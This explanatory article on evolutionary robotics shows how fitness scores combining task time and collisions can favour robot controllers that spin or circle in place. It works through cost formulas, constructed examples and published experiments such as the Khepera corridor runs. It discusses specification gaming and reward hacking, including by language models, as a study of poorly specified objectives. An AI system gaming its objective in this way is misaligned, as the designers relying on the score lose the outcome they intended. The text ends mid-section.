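# Evolved robots that spin in place when scored on task time and collisions

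## How a robot controller is evolved and scored

In evolutionary robotics, researchers evolve control programs for robots instead of writing them by hand. They test many programs, score each one, and copy the best with small random changes. A designer who wants a robot to reach a goal quickly and without collisions may end up with one that turns on the spot until time runs out. If the score penalizes collisions heavily enough, this robot ranks above one that reaches the goal with a few bumps on the way, because it never hits anything.

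Researchers have described robots spinning in place under scores that reward fast wheels and clear space around the robot. There seems to be no first-hand published report of this under a score that explicitly adds up time and collisions, so that version is best treated as a constructed example, though it is simple enough to work through exactly.

The program being evolved is the controller, the part of the robot that takes in sensor information, processes it and issues commands to the motors. This definition comes from *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008), a survey that concentrates on work with real robots. In roughly 40% of the work in the field, the controller was a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Nelson and colleagues' point about the word "navigation" is relevant to the spinning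 robot. Many papers use it for moving about without hitting anything, but strictly it means travelling to and from particular places.

### One generation, step by step

In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) evolved controllers for a simulated TurtleBot 4, a two-wheeled robot that had to fetch objects from one end of an arena and carry them to a nest at the other. Each controller is a network with 21 inputs (distances to nearby things, the type of ground underneath, the direction of a light, and whether the robot is holding an object), eight intermediate units, and two outputs, which set the robot's forward speed and turning rate. Evolution changes the weights of the network's 184 connections. For the first 100 controllers, the researchers drew every weight at random from between −0.5 and 0.5.

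Random controllers rarely do anything sensible. The course chapter *Evolutionary robotics* (Wahde, 2007) describes a simulated robot that had to push rubbish to the edges of an arena. Its controllers were lists of if-then rules rather than networks. The early generations did little more than run in circles near their starting position, though a few scored by happening to knock into something.

Next, each controller gets a trial, in which the software loads it into the robot, lets it run for a fixed time and records a score. In the full fetching task of Leopardi and colleagues, a trial lasted four simulated minutes, and the score was the number of objects in the nest at the end. One hundred controllers over 100 generations make about 10,000 trials, which would take a physical robot four weeks of continuous running. Even in simulation, a run took about ten days. Silva, Correia and Christensen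 (2016) explain in *Evolutionary Robotics* that such long running times are one reason most researchers evolve controllers in simulation and move only the finished controller to a real robot.

A single trial is a noisy measure, since a poor controller can get an easy starting position. Wahde's cleaning robots usually faced five different arrangements of rubbish, and he gives two ways to combine the results, which are to take the average or to take the worst. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a textbook chapter, shows the benefit of averaging with a simulated two-legged walker on random terrain. Selection on single trials reached only 220 to 230 points. Selection on the average of 16 trials took sixteen times as much computation, but produced a controller that averaged over 300 points in 100 fresh trials.

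The algorithm then selects parents. Leopardi and colleagues used tournaments of two, in which the algorithm draws two controllers at random and makes the one with the better score a parent. Larger tournaments give low-scoring controllers less chance of becoming parents. The rule in *Neuromorphic Control for 3D Navigation in Minecraft Using Genetic Algorithms* (2026) would give tournaments of seven for a population of 100. With either size, only the order of the scores counts, not how far apart they are. Many algorithms also copy the best controller or controllers unchanged into the next generation, so that they aren't lost if the random draw leaves them out.

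Offspring can differ from their parents through crossover and mutation. Crossover builds a new list of weights from parts of two parents' lists. *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025) uses it in experiments with the small e-puck robot, but Leopardi and colleagues did not use it. Mutation changes individual weights at random. In the TurtleBot runs, each weight had a 2% chance of a small random shift, so three or four weights changed per offspring on average. The new population then goes back to the trial stage, and the cycle repeats. Controllers for the full task took about 30 generations to regularly deliver even one object. By generation 100, the best ones delivered five of the seven objects on average.

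### Why turning on the spot touches nothing

The usual robot in these experiments is 5 to 20 centimetres across and has two drive wheels on a common axle, each with its own motor. Engineers call the arrangement a differential drive. Let L and R be the speeds of the left and right wheels along the ground, with backward motion counted as negative, and let d be the distance between the wheels. The motion then follows from two formulas, which Columbia University's *CS W4733 NOTES* derive from the geometry:

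forward speed = (R + L) / 2

turning rate = (R − L) / d

The robot's forward speed is the mean of its two wheel speeds, and its turning rate, in radians per second, depends only on the difference between them. If the left wheel runs at 2 units per second, the right wheel at 4, and the wheels are 2 units apart, the robot moves forward at 3 units per second while turning at 1 radian per second. Dividing the forward speed by the turning rate gives the radius of its circular path, which is 3 units. Any pair of constant, unequal wheel speeds produces a circle of some size, which probably largely explains why untrained robots drive in circles.

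The circle gets smaller as the two wheel speeds come closer to cancelling. With one wheel stopped, the robot pivots about that wheel. When the speeds are equal and opposite, R + L is zero, so the forward speed and turning radius are both zero and the robot spins in place. The Columbia notes give an example for the Khepera, a small laboratory robot with wheels of 8 millimetres radius and an axle of 53 millimetres. With its wheels turning in opposite directions at 10 radians per second, it makes a quarter turn in 0.52 seconds. In a one-minute trial it would turn around about 29 times, and each wheel would roll 4.8 metres without moving the robot's centre.

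Whether a robot can turn in place safely depends on the shape of its body. A round robot with its axle through the centre covers the same patch of floor at every heading, so if it is clear of obstacles when it starts turning, it stays clear. *Eight Degrees of Difficulty*, an article by the robotics company PickNik, gives this as the reason round robots are common. Lecture notes on motion planning from UC Irvine leave rotation out of the problem when the robot is circular, since turning cannot help it through a gap. A square robot's corners are about 41% farther from its centre than the middles of its sides, so they will hit a wall right next to it as it turns. A round robot can also hit things if its axle is off centre, because an offset of one centimetre adds one centimetre to the radius of the disc it sweeps, and no body shape prevents a collision when another robot drives into it.

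Turning on the spot uses time and battery. LaValle (2020), in *A differential drive*, a section of his textbook on planning, notes that rotations seem to add nothing to a path if it is measured by the distance the midpoint of the axle travels, but that they do add to it if one counts time or wheel rotation. Like distance, a collision count does not increase when the robot turns on the spot, whether it turns 29 times or 2,900.

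Extra trials guard against lucky controllers, but they don't help against robots that spin in place. Among fixed obstacles, a round robot that turns on the spot does equally well from every clear starting position, so averaging over trials doesn't change its score. Scoring each controller by its worst trial even favours spinning, because a robot that travels will eventually have a bad trial.

### What the score measures and what the designer wants

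The fitness function is the formula that turns a robot's behaviour in a trial into the score by which evolution selects. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot, whose score could be the distance it walks before it falls. Wheeled robots often have to meet two goals at once. In a course exercise at EPFL (2024), the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, students evolve a controller for a two-wheeled cart that must get through its environment as fast as possible while avoiding obstacles. Selection requires a single score for each controller, so whoever writes the fitness function has to decide how heavily to weigh collisions against speed.

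Designers calculate that number in different ways. Some measure only the outcome, as Leopardi and colleagues did when they counted objects in the nest. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of evolved e-puck robots, scores only the time the robots spend over food, on the grounds that rewarding particular behaviours can steer the search toward the designer's own solution. Other designers combine several measures. The fitness function in *NEAT-NC* (2026), a method for evolving robot path planners, adds five terms at every time step, for reaching the goal, displacement, smooth steering, collisions and having the goal in view, with more reward for arriving in fewer steps. A score with several parts gives the search more guidance, but Wahde remarks that it always raises the problem of how to weight the parts against each other.

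The scoring formula is usually a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the designer optimises in place of the real goal. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives a typical case, a sensor reading that stands in for a physical state. Proxies can be harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the score covers only the attic and the bedroom, it may treat two unequal jobs as equal, but it never ranks a worse job above a better one. If it covers only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the second.

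Skalse and colleagues call a proxy "hackable" if there are two behaviours, A and B, where B ranks higher on the proxy but A ranks higher on the true objective. For these robots, A is driving to the goal with a few bumps and B is spinning in place. The designer prefers A, and whether B scores higher can be calculated. The definition is strict because one such pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, however unlikely a search is to end up at B.

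When a search produces a robot that scores well by spinning in place, the result is specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which studies language models, requires that the developers or users did not intend the behaviour and that it scores highly on the evaluation function. A spinning robot with a low score doesn't meet the second condition and is just a bad controller, like many others in every early generation.

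Wahde's chapter describes an experiment in which Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues evolved simulated wheeled robots to push a box. One of the scores they tried used only signals available on the robot itself. It penalised weak readings from the front sensors, slow wheels and a difference in speed between the two wheels. A robot pushing a box does well on all three, but so does a robot that drives into a wall and stays there with its wheels slipping. The score performed poorly, reportedly because it rewarded pushing against walls.

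The procedure can produce robots that spin in place without any motive to cheat. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution has neither foresight nor intention. The selection step uses a list of scores, with no record of what the robots did to earn them. The controller converts sensor readings into wheel speeds, and in the TurtleBot experiments the score was not among its 21 inputs. A controller whose random weights happen to drive the wheels in opposite directions has no aim of avoiding collisions or running down the clock. The algorithm scores it at the end of the trial and copies it if its score is higher than its rival's. Krakovna and colleagues trace specification gaming to how the designer specified the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

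## How the weights on time and collisions decide whether spinning wins

Suppose a designer gives each controller a cost that adds up its task time and its collisions, and the algorithm favours the controllers with the lowest cost. Let T be the task time, L the time limit and C the collision count. The designer chooses a weight a for time and a weight b for collisions:

J = a(T / L) + bC

Dividing by the time limit turns the task time into a fraction between 0 and 1. A robot that never reaches its goal gets T = L, so a spinning robot pays the whole charge for time and nothing for collisions, and its cost is a. A robot that arrives after a fraction f of the time limit, with c collisions on the way, costs af + bc. The spinning robot has the lower cost if

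a < af + bc

which rearranges to

b / a > (1 − f) / c

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. Its numerator is the share of the time limit that the travelling robot saves by arriving, and its denominator is the number of collisions it has on the way. The left-hand side is the penalty for one collision, measured in time limits. If b/a is 0.3 and the limit is 60 seconds, a collision is penalised as much as 18 seconds of delay. A designer choosing b is therefore deciding how many seconds of delay to accept to avoid one collision, which is probably easier to judge than b itself.

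A robot that arrives early without any collisions beats the spinning robot at any weights, as long as time counts for something.

### A constructed example

This example uses invented numbers to compare the spinning robot with three robots that reach the goal. With a = 1, the spinning robot always gets a penalty of 1.0. The clumsy robot needs 90% of the time limit and has six collisions. The average one needs 40% and has two. The skilled one also needs 40% but has 0.2 collisions per trial, or one in every five trials.

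| Robot | f | c | Break-even ratio | Cost at b = 0.01 | Cost at b = 0.1 | Cost at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.9 | 6 | 0.017 | 0.96 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Average | 0.4 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Skilled | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| Spinning | 1 | 0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At b = 0.1, the average robot has a penalty of 0.6, which is lower than the spinning robot's. At b = 0.5, its penalty is 1.4, which is higher than the spinning robot's, although it drives exactly as before. The skilled robot beats the spinning robot at every weight in the table, while the clumsy one beats it only at the lowest weight, by 0.04.

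The break-even ratios of the clumsy and the skilled robot differ by a factor of 180, so the point at which a score starts to favour spinning depends on which robots are in the population. With b = 0.1, the score would favour spinning in a first generation made up of clumsy robots and a few spinning ones, but it would favour travelling if the population also included average or skilled robots. Evolution may never produce those better robots once spinning ones have taken over.

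Speed helps a robot only up to a point, because f cannot fall below zero and so the break-even ratio cannot exceed 1/c. For a robot with two collisions, that limit is 0.5, so at b = 0.5 it would need fewer collisions to beat the spinning robot, no matter how fast it drives.

Failed trials lower the ratio further. If the average robot reaches the goal in only half its trials and still has two collisions per trial, its average time saving drops from 60% of the limit to 30%, and its break-even ratio drops from 0.3 to 0.15. Scoring by the worst trial lowers the ratio even more. The skilled robot's worst trial in five has one collision and a penalty of 0.4 + b, so its break-even ratio is 0.6 instead of 3.

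### A published score that adds time and collisions

Whitbrook, Aickelin and Garibaldi, in *Genetic-Algorithm Seeding of Idiotypic Networks for Mobile-Robot Navigation*, used a score very close to J. Their simulated e-puck had to cross three rooms to a finish line by following blue markers to doors, which closed behind it. The controller paired each of eight situations, such as a visible marker or an obstacle on the left, with a behaviour, and evolution changed the behaviours and their settings. The score was t + c, the time in seconds plus the number of collisions, so one collision added as much to the score as one second.

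Lower scores were better. The time limit was 1,250 seconds, and robots that failed to finish received an extra 1,000 seconds if they had passed through no doors, 750 for one door and 500 for two. A robot that spun at the starting point would thus score 2,250.

One stopping rule in the simpler of the two test worlds required the five fittest robots to average under 400 seconds and under 60 collisions. A robot at those limits scores 460, so spinning isn't close to competitive. If each collision adds ρ seconds to the score, this robot ties with the spinning one when 400 + 60ρ = 2,250, or when ρ is about 31. Whitbrook and colleagues report that highly successful sets of behaviours evolved within about 25 minutes of computing, which fits this arithmetic.

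An early robot that blunders about the first room until time runs out scores 2,250 plus its collisions, and so ranks below a robot that spins. Getting through one door lowers the penalty to 2,000 plus collisions, so a robot that does this beats the spinning robot only if it has fewer than 250 collisions. At the collision rate of the robot in the last paragraph, about one every 6.7 seconds, it would have 188 by the end of the trial and win narrowly, but at twice that rate it would lose.

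Whitbrook and colleagues used roulette-wheel selection, which reduces the effect of these score differences. A robot's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1/(t + c), so a robot with a score of 460 is about five times as likely to become a parent as one with 2,250. In a tournament of two, the robot with 460 would win every time. Roulette-wheel selection therefore gives a spinning robot some chance of having offspring when it scores badly, but reduces its advantage when it scores slightly better than its rivals.

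Whitbrook, Aickelin and Garibaldi (2010), in *The Transfer of Evolved Artificial Immune System Behaviours*, kept the collision weight at 1 during evolution but raised it to 8 when they rated the finished sets of behaviours for use on another robot. In the harder test world of the earlier study, which had more obstacles and another robot wandering about in each room, the corresponding mark for ending a run was 600 seconds and 90 collisions. With each collision counted as eight seconds, a robot at that mark would score 600 + 720 = 1,320. The spinning robot would still lose with its 2,250, but only because that score includes a 1,000-point penalty for not finishing. Without the penalty, it would score 1,250 and win.

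This is the closest published match to the cost J, and spinning did not win in it.

### Seconds, minutes and what counts as one collision

The effect of giving both terms a weight of 1 depends on the units. If time is measured in minutes, each collision adds as much to the score as a minute of task time instead of a second. The robot that needed 400 seconds and had 60 collisions then scores 6.7 + 60 = 66.7. The spinning robot's 2,250 seconds become 37.5 minutes, so it wins.

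The rule for counting collisions matters just as much. If a robot scrapes along a wall for a second, one designer may count one collision, while another may penalize every time step of contact. Singh and Makhabel (2026) used the second rule in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* when they trained a navigation program in a simulated maze. They deducted 0.5 points for each 0.05-second step in which the robot touched a wall, so a full second of contact would lose it 10 points. A designer who copied the 0.5 but counted separate contacts would deduct only 0.5 points for the same scrape, one-twentieth as much.

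Changing the time limit also affects the two kinds of score differently. If time enters in raw seconds, doubling the limit doubles the spinning robot's time penalty but does not change the travelling robot's, so a long enough limit always makes travelling worthwhile. In J, the spinning robot's penalty stays at a. A longer limit only shrinks f, and the ceiling of 1/c still applies.

Multiplying collisions by the population's mean time divided by its mean collision count gives both terms the same average, but it also makes the penalty for a collision depend on how the population behaves. As a constructed example, suppose travelling robots take 400 seconds and have 60 collisions each, while spinning robots have no collisions but use up a limit of 1,250 seconds, with no extra penalty for failing to finish. If every robot travels, each collision adds 6.7 seconds and each robot scores 800, where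 lower is better. If half the robots spin, the mean time rises to 825 seconds and the mean collision count falls to 30, so each collision adds 27.5 seconds. Travelling robots then score 2,050 and spinning robots score 1,250. Spinning wins when travelling robots make up less than about 74% of the population, and every additional spinning robot increases the penalty for a collision. Calculating the factor once and then keeping it fixed avoids this.

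### Scores that reward spinning, or crashing, at almost any weight

Some choices make the exact weights nearly irrelevant. If the designer sets a, the weight on time, to zero, the spinning robot receives no penalty. A robot that travels without colliding also receives none, so selection doesn't favour it over the spinning one, and a robot that collides even once scores worse than both.

*Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (Quiñones-Ramírez, Ríos-Martínez and Uc-Cetina, 2023) went further, with a score that rewarded the robot for lasting longer. It used reinforcement learning, in which a single program adjusts itself by trial and error to collect more reward, instead of selection among many programs. A simulated TurtleBot 2 earned 0.1 points for every time step without a collision and lost 10 for a crash, which ended the trial. Driving in circles for the full 400 steps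 would earn 40 points, as much as any other way of avoiding a crash. The researchers anticipated this and also tested their programs on a circuit whose walls left no room to drive in circles, where the best program crashed in 48% of trials.

When Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues gave the robot a goal, they compared two rewards. Both gave 10 points for arriving and depended at each step on the robot's speed and whether it faced the goal, but one also subtracted a constant penalty per step. With the penalty, the robot reached the goal in 96.9% of test trials and took 79 steps on average. Without it, the robot succeeded in 67.9% of trials and took 173 steps. The researchers suggest that the program trained without the penalty may have learned to collect points by driving around. Both programs mostly failed from unfamiliar starting positions, where the gap in success rates was smaller, 35.5% with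 the penalty and 22.6% without it.

A designer can also remove the time penalty by accident, if the software records task time only for robots that arrive and enters zero for the rest. The spinning robot's penalty is then zero, while even a perfect traveller's is af, so spinning wins at any positive weights. Setting the task time to the limit for robots that never arrive prevents this, but it doesn't help a robot that tries and fails. That robot's penalty is a + bc, which is higher than the spinning robot's at any positive b, however near the goal it got. In the first generations of a hard task, nearly all the robots that travel may fail this way.

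If the trial ends at the first crash and the score counts only the time elapsed, a robot that crashes early can score better than one that spins. A robot that crashes after a fraction g of the time limit receives a penalty of ag + b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, driving into a wall after 5% of the limit gives a penalty of 0.15, compared with 1.0 for spinning and 0.4 for reaching the goal without touching anything. Raising b far enough removes the advantage of crashing early, but it also makes spinning more attractive relative to any behavior that risks a collision.

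The goal reward with the constant penalty comes close to this case. A robot that circles far from the goal faces towards it about as often as away from it, so it loses roughly 0.4 points per step on average. After 25 steps it has lost as many points as it would by crashing, and by the training limit of 350 steps it would have lost about 140. Crashing at once would therefore score much better than circling until the limit. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues mention that the robots mostly crashed quickly while learning, though untrained robots would probably do that under any reward.

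*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had to move its tip to a goal without entering any pillars, with a penalty for every step. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the trial, and the version without the added safety term ended up colliding in 100% of trials. The researchers then let trials continue after a collision. They don't say that the step penalty caused the collisions, but the reward structure suggests it did, since ending a trial early avoided further penalties.

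Other designers heavily penalize ending a trial early. The reward in *Learning Dynamic Weight Adjustment for Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning in Crowd Navigation* (2024) sums terms for time, collisions and reaching the goal. The program loses 150 points for a collision above a safe speed and 50 for a slower one, and gains 50 for arriving. If the trial ends early because the planner repeatedly fails to find a safe path, it loses 1,500 points, as much as for ten fast collisions. The other terms can make caution the better strategy, because a robot that arrives after one fast collision has lost a net 100 points before the time penalty. It would have scored higher by staying still, unless waiting lost it more than that.

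Counting the full time limit for any trial that ends in a crash removes the advantage of crashing early, because each crash then gets a penalty of a + b, which is worse than the penalty for spinning. Suppose a robot crashes in a fraction q of its trials and arrives cleanly in the others, using a fraction f of the time limit. It beats spinning if b/a is less than (1 − q)(1 − f)/q. For a robot that takes 40% of the limit when it arrives, this threshold is 0.6 if it crashes in half its trials and 0.067 if it crashes in nine out of ten.

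### What happens as the penalty rises

*Flies as Ship Captains?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2016) describes what is probably the closest thing to a test of the break-even ratio, although its subject is insect behaviour. Real fruit flies tend to stop walking when another fly moves across their view from back to front, and keep walking when it moves from front to back. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tested whether a penalty for collisions alone could make this habit evolve. They evolved simulated flies that each met 100 moving objects, one at a time. At every time step, a fly's controller either moved it ahead or stopped it. In each encounter, the fly earned up to one point, depending on how much of the time it walked, and lost a fixed amount if it collided.

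The experiment tested penalties of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 points, with 20 runs of 50,000 generations for each. With high penalties, the flies evolved to stay where they were. With low ones, they kept walking and mostly ignored collisions. The intended strategy evolved only at penalties of 2 and 3, and not in every run. The best example, a fly from a run with a penalty of 2, followed the rule in 97 of the 100 encounters.

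A rough calculation shows why the change occurs where it does. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami arranged the encounters so that every object moving from back to front would hit a fly that kept walking. By their measure, a fly that never stops would follow the rule half the time, which implies that about half the objects moved from back to front. If the other objects never hit it, a fly that always walks scores 100 points minus 50 times the penalty. A fly that never moves scores zero. The two scores are equal at a penalty of 2. At a penalty of 1, the constant walker is 50 points ahead, and at 10 it is 400 points behind.

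But the intended strategy should beat both at every penalty above 1. A fly that walks past the harmless objects and pauses briefly for the others has few collisions, so a heavier penalty hardly affects its score. Yet this strategy failed to evolve at penalties of 5 and 10. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute this to high penalties discouraging walking, which kept the flies from exploring other strategies. The break-even calculation predicts which of two existing behaviours will win, but it doesn't predict whether evolution will find a third that is better than both.

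Research on reinforcement learning supports this. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the three main parts of navigation rewards are goal, collisions and time, their weights vary from study to study, and a large collision penalty may limit exploration. In *Trajectory First* (2025), researchers deliberately raised the collision penalty in a task where a robot had to press a button. One training method then produced only cautious programs that never touched the button. A second method, which started from trajectories that already scored well, still solved the task under the same penalty. Whether a collision penalty is too heavy may therefore depend on where the search starts.

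### Why spinning and not standing still

Standing still, as the simulated flies did, gets exactly the same score under J as spinning, because both use the full time limit and touch nothing. The score therefore can't explain a preference for spinning, which probably comes from the way controllers set wheel speeds. The explanation below is inferred from the geometry of a two-wheeled robot, not from experimental results.

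A robot stands still only when both wheel speeds are zero, but it turns in a tight circle whenever they are roughly equal and opposite, however fast the wheels turn. If each wheel's speed is random, with every value between full reverse and full forward equally likely, about one pair of speeds in six gives a tight circle. Tight here means a radius of less than a tenth of the distance between the wheels, or about 5 millimetres on the Khepera. Only one pair in 400 keeps the robot nearly still, with both wheels below 5% of full speed.

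Spinning also tolerates errors better than standing still does. A small mutation can add 4 millimetres per second to both wheels of a motionless Khepera, which then creeps forward in a straight line and covers 24 centimetres in a minute. That may be enough to reach a wall. If the wheels were already running at 80 millimetres per second in opposite directions, the same mutation would move the robot forward at the same speed, but the robot would keep turning and stay on a circle with a radius of 1.3 millimetres.

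The argument depends on how the controller's outputs translate into motion. Real networks don't produce evenly spread wheel speeds, and their outputs change with what the sensors detect. A network that can only drive its wheels forwards, with zero as the lowest speed, can easily stand still but can't turn on the spot. The simulated flies had a single output for moving or stopping, so they couldn't have spun. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues gave their TurtleBot 2 no action for standing still, and its lowest forward speed was 0.2 metres per second. At its fastest turning rate it could drive in a circle with a radius of 38 centimetres, so the behaviour they worried about was circling. The e-puck used by Whitbrook and colleagues had six types of behaviour, including turning on the spot, and all of them had a minimum speed above zero. If the weights had favoured doing nothing, the robots could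 have spun but not stood still.

In 1994, Ram, Boone, Arkin and Pearce used a genetic algorithm to tune the strengths of ready-made behaviours, such as moving to the goal and avoiding obstacles, rather than to evolve a whole controller. They tuned these for a simulated robot whose obstacles changed every generation. *Case-Based Reactive Navigation* (Ram, Arkin and colleagues, 1997) explains that in this type of system each behaviour produces a vector for the robot's direction and speed, and the system adds the vectors together. If the pull towards the goal and the random wandering were both set to zero, the robot would stop once it was clear of obstacles, because nothing in the sum would make it spin.

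There is some evidence that evolved robots circle even when resting would serve them better. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), researchers evolved a group of robots that had to share a resource to stay alive. Ten of 30 runs never scored much better than the random controllers they began with, and in some of these the robots moved slowly in small circles. Lower wheel speeds saved energy, so the robots survived longer and scored slightly more. Stopping completely would presumably have saved even more energy. The score was quite different from J, so this case supports only the point that exact rest is hard to evolve.

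Checking for motionless wheels can identify a robot at rest, but not one that spins in place. Whitbrook and colleagues used a better test, which replaced a behaviour if the robot's sensed situation had stayed the same for 60 seconds, because this most likely meant that the robot had not moved anywhere. But if a robot turns on the spot in a room with a marker, the marker may come in and out of view, which keeps changing the sensed situation. If the robot responds to both situations by turning, its behaviour may never be replaced.

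Singh and Makhabel used separate reward terms to discourage standing still and spinning on the spot. Their maze program earned 0.02 points per step for moving forward faster than 0.05 metres per second, which was meant to stop it from standing still to avoid collision penalties. It also lost 0.005 points per step for each radian per second of turning, because without this penalty it tended to spin at the gaps between corridors. Under these two terms, a robot could still gain points by driving in a tight circle. At 0.06 metres per second and the maximum turning rate of 1.5 radians per second, the circle would have a radius of 4 centimetres, which fits easily into a corridor 40 centimetres wide. The robot would gain 0.0125 points per step, or 7.5 over a full trial of 600 steps, while a motionless robot would get nothing. Solving the maze was worth about 150 points, and the trained program solved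 it in all of its final 100 test runs.

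## Scores for wheel speed and clearance: the Khepera experiments

A designer who wants a robot to roam without hitting walls may get one that stands still, then one that spins, then one that circles, as they revise the score. If the score counts the time steps without wall contact, a robot that never moves gets the maximum. Adding a reward for movement puts a motionless robot at a disadvantage, but the robot can earn that reward by spinning on the spot. If only forward movement earns points, spinning earns none, but the robot can still earn them by driving in small circles. Such a score also gives no credit for backing out of a corner, although the designer probably doesn't object to reversing.

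Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada observed part of this sequence on a real robot in the early 1990s. Their scores used only wheel speeds and distance from obstacles, and one version produced robots that drove in circles.

### A corridor and three factors

*Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (Floreano and Mondada, 1994) describes how controllers were evolved on a Khepera robot without simulation. The robot is round and 5.5 centimetres across, with six infrared sensors at the front and two at the back. It drove in a loop-shaped corridor about 80 by 50 centimetres on the outside. The corridor was only 8 to 12 centimetres wide, so some sensors responded to a wall most of the time.

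The neural network connected the eight sensors directly to the two wheels. Eighty controllers ran in turn on the same robot, each for 80 actions of 0.3 seconds. Between controllers the robot moved at random for five seconds, so that the next controller would not just start where the last one had stopped. A generation took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations about 65 hours.

The fitness function was

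Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

which the software calculated at every action and added up over the trial. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1:

- V is the average speed of the two wheels.
- Δv is the difference between their speeds, with backward motion counted as negative. It reaches 1 when the wheels run at full speed in opposite directions.
- i is the reading of whichever proximity sensor responds most strongly. It is close to 0 in open space and rises as the robot nears a wall.

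*Evolutionary Mobile Robotics* (Floreano, 1997) explains what each factor is for. Without V, a robot could get the maximum score by standing still far from a wall. Without the straightness factor, 1 − √Δv, it could do so by spinning fast in an open spot, because V does not depend on which way the wheels turn. Without 1 − i, evolution would produce robots that drive straight at full speed until they crash.

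Because the score is a product, a zero in any factor makes the score for that step zero, whereas in a weighted sum such as J a robot can make up for a zero on one measure with another. The product has no separate weights for time and collisions, so it has no break-even ratio.

Neither this score nor the one in Floreano and Mondada's later homing experiment includes a task time or a collision count. The corridor has no finish line. Because i measures how near a wall is, a robot that drives close to a wall loses points at every step, even if it never touches it. A collision that the sensors miss can affect the score only through V. Floreano reports that robots driving backwards, with only two sensors to guide them, sometimes got stuck against obstacles they couldn't detect, and that V was then close to zero. Presumably this was because the wheels stalled. If they had slipped, as they could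 in the box-pushing experiment, V would have stayed high. The Khepera experiments can therefore show whether spinning scores well when robots are scored on motion and clearance, but not how heavily a designer can penalise collisions before spinning scores higher than travelling to a goal.

### What the straightness factor changes

Floreano and Mondada plotted their function for i = 0.4, and the table below uses the same value to compare four ways of moving. The scores are calculated from the formula, not measured. The circle has a radius of 15 centimetres, which is too large for the corridor but useful for comparison. To drive this circle with its outer wheel at full speed, a Khepera runs its inner wheel at 70% of full speed.

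| Behaviour | With 1 − √Δv | With 1 − Δv | No straightness factor | No straightness factor, opposite wheel speeds cancel in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at 60% of full speed | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Circle, outer wheel at full speed | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pivot about a stopped wheel | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Spin with both wheels at full speed | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The spinning robot scores 0.60 without the straightness factor, well above the straight run, but zero with it, however fast its wheels turn. It outscores the straight run without the factor because it can run its wheels at full speed while staying in place, whereas a robot travelling through a narrow corridor has to slow down to avoid the walls. In open space, i would fall towards zero and the spinning robot's score without the factor would rise towards 1.

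The square root increases the penalty for small differences in wheel speed. If Δv is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, so the robot loses 10% of its score instead of 1%. On a Khepera with a top speed of 80 millimetres per second in either direction, a Δv of 0.01 is a difference of 1.6 millimetres per second between the wheels. A robot moving at 48 millimetres per second would then follow a curve with a radius of 1.6 metres, which is hard to tell from a straight line in a small arena. At the same speed, it would lose 20% of its score on a curve with a radius of 40 centimetres, and half at a radius of about 6 centimetres.

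The second column gives the scores with the plain difference, which is enough to stop spinning. The circle still scores higher than the straight run, though, at 0.43 to 0.36. With the square root, the circle's score drops to 0.31, below that of the straight run.

A robot can still turn at corners under this penalty, which applies only at steps where the wheel speeds differ. A robot that turns on the spot for two of its 80 actions loses at most 2.5% of the maximum score, while one that circles loses part of its score at every step.

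### The circling robots

Mondada and Floreano report in *Evolution of neural control structures* that they began with a score that had no straightness factor, V(1 − i), which seemed to them the best indicator of the behaviour they wanted. In these preliminary runs, evolution produced robots that drove in circles a little smaller than the largest open space available. Mondada and Floreano call this "very smart", since it kept the wheels turning fast and the robot away from obstacles, but it wasn't what they had in mind. They added the straightness factor to penalise turning, and tried several variations before settling on the square root.

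This is a documented case of circling under a score for speed and clearance, but the account is only a few sentences long and gives neither the scores nor the number of runs. The formula explains why the circles were large. On a wider circle, the inner wheel's speed is closer to the outer wheel's, so the average is higher. With the outer wheel at full speed, V is 0.65 at a radius of 5 centimetres and 0.85 at 15 centimetres. A circle that almost fills the space therefore gives the highest V possible before the walls start to raise i.

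It's less clear why the robots circled instead of spinning in place, which would have given V = 1. One possible reason is that the inner wheel of a circling robot would have to slow down, stop and then reverse, and V would fall to 0.5 at the pivot, when the wheel stops, before rising again. Small mutations to a circling robot would tend to lower its score, even though a full-speed spin would raise it.

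Published versions of the score also differ in how they calculate V. *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counter-propagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation* (2020) bases one of its two fitness functions on an earlier score of this form, but defines V as the absolute value of the sum of the wheel speeds. Equal and opposite speeds then cancel, so a robot that spins in place scores zero even without a straightness factor. A robot that drives in a circle still scores 0.51, as the last column of the table shows, so this change alone would eliminate spinning but might lead to circling instead.

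### From spinning to laps of the corridor

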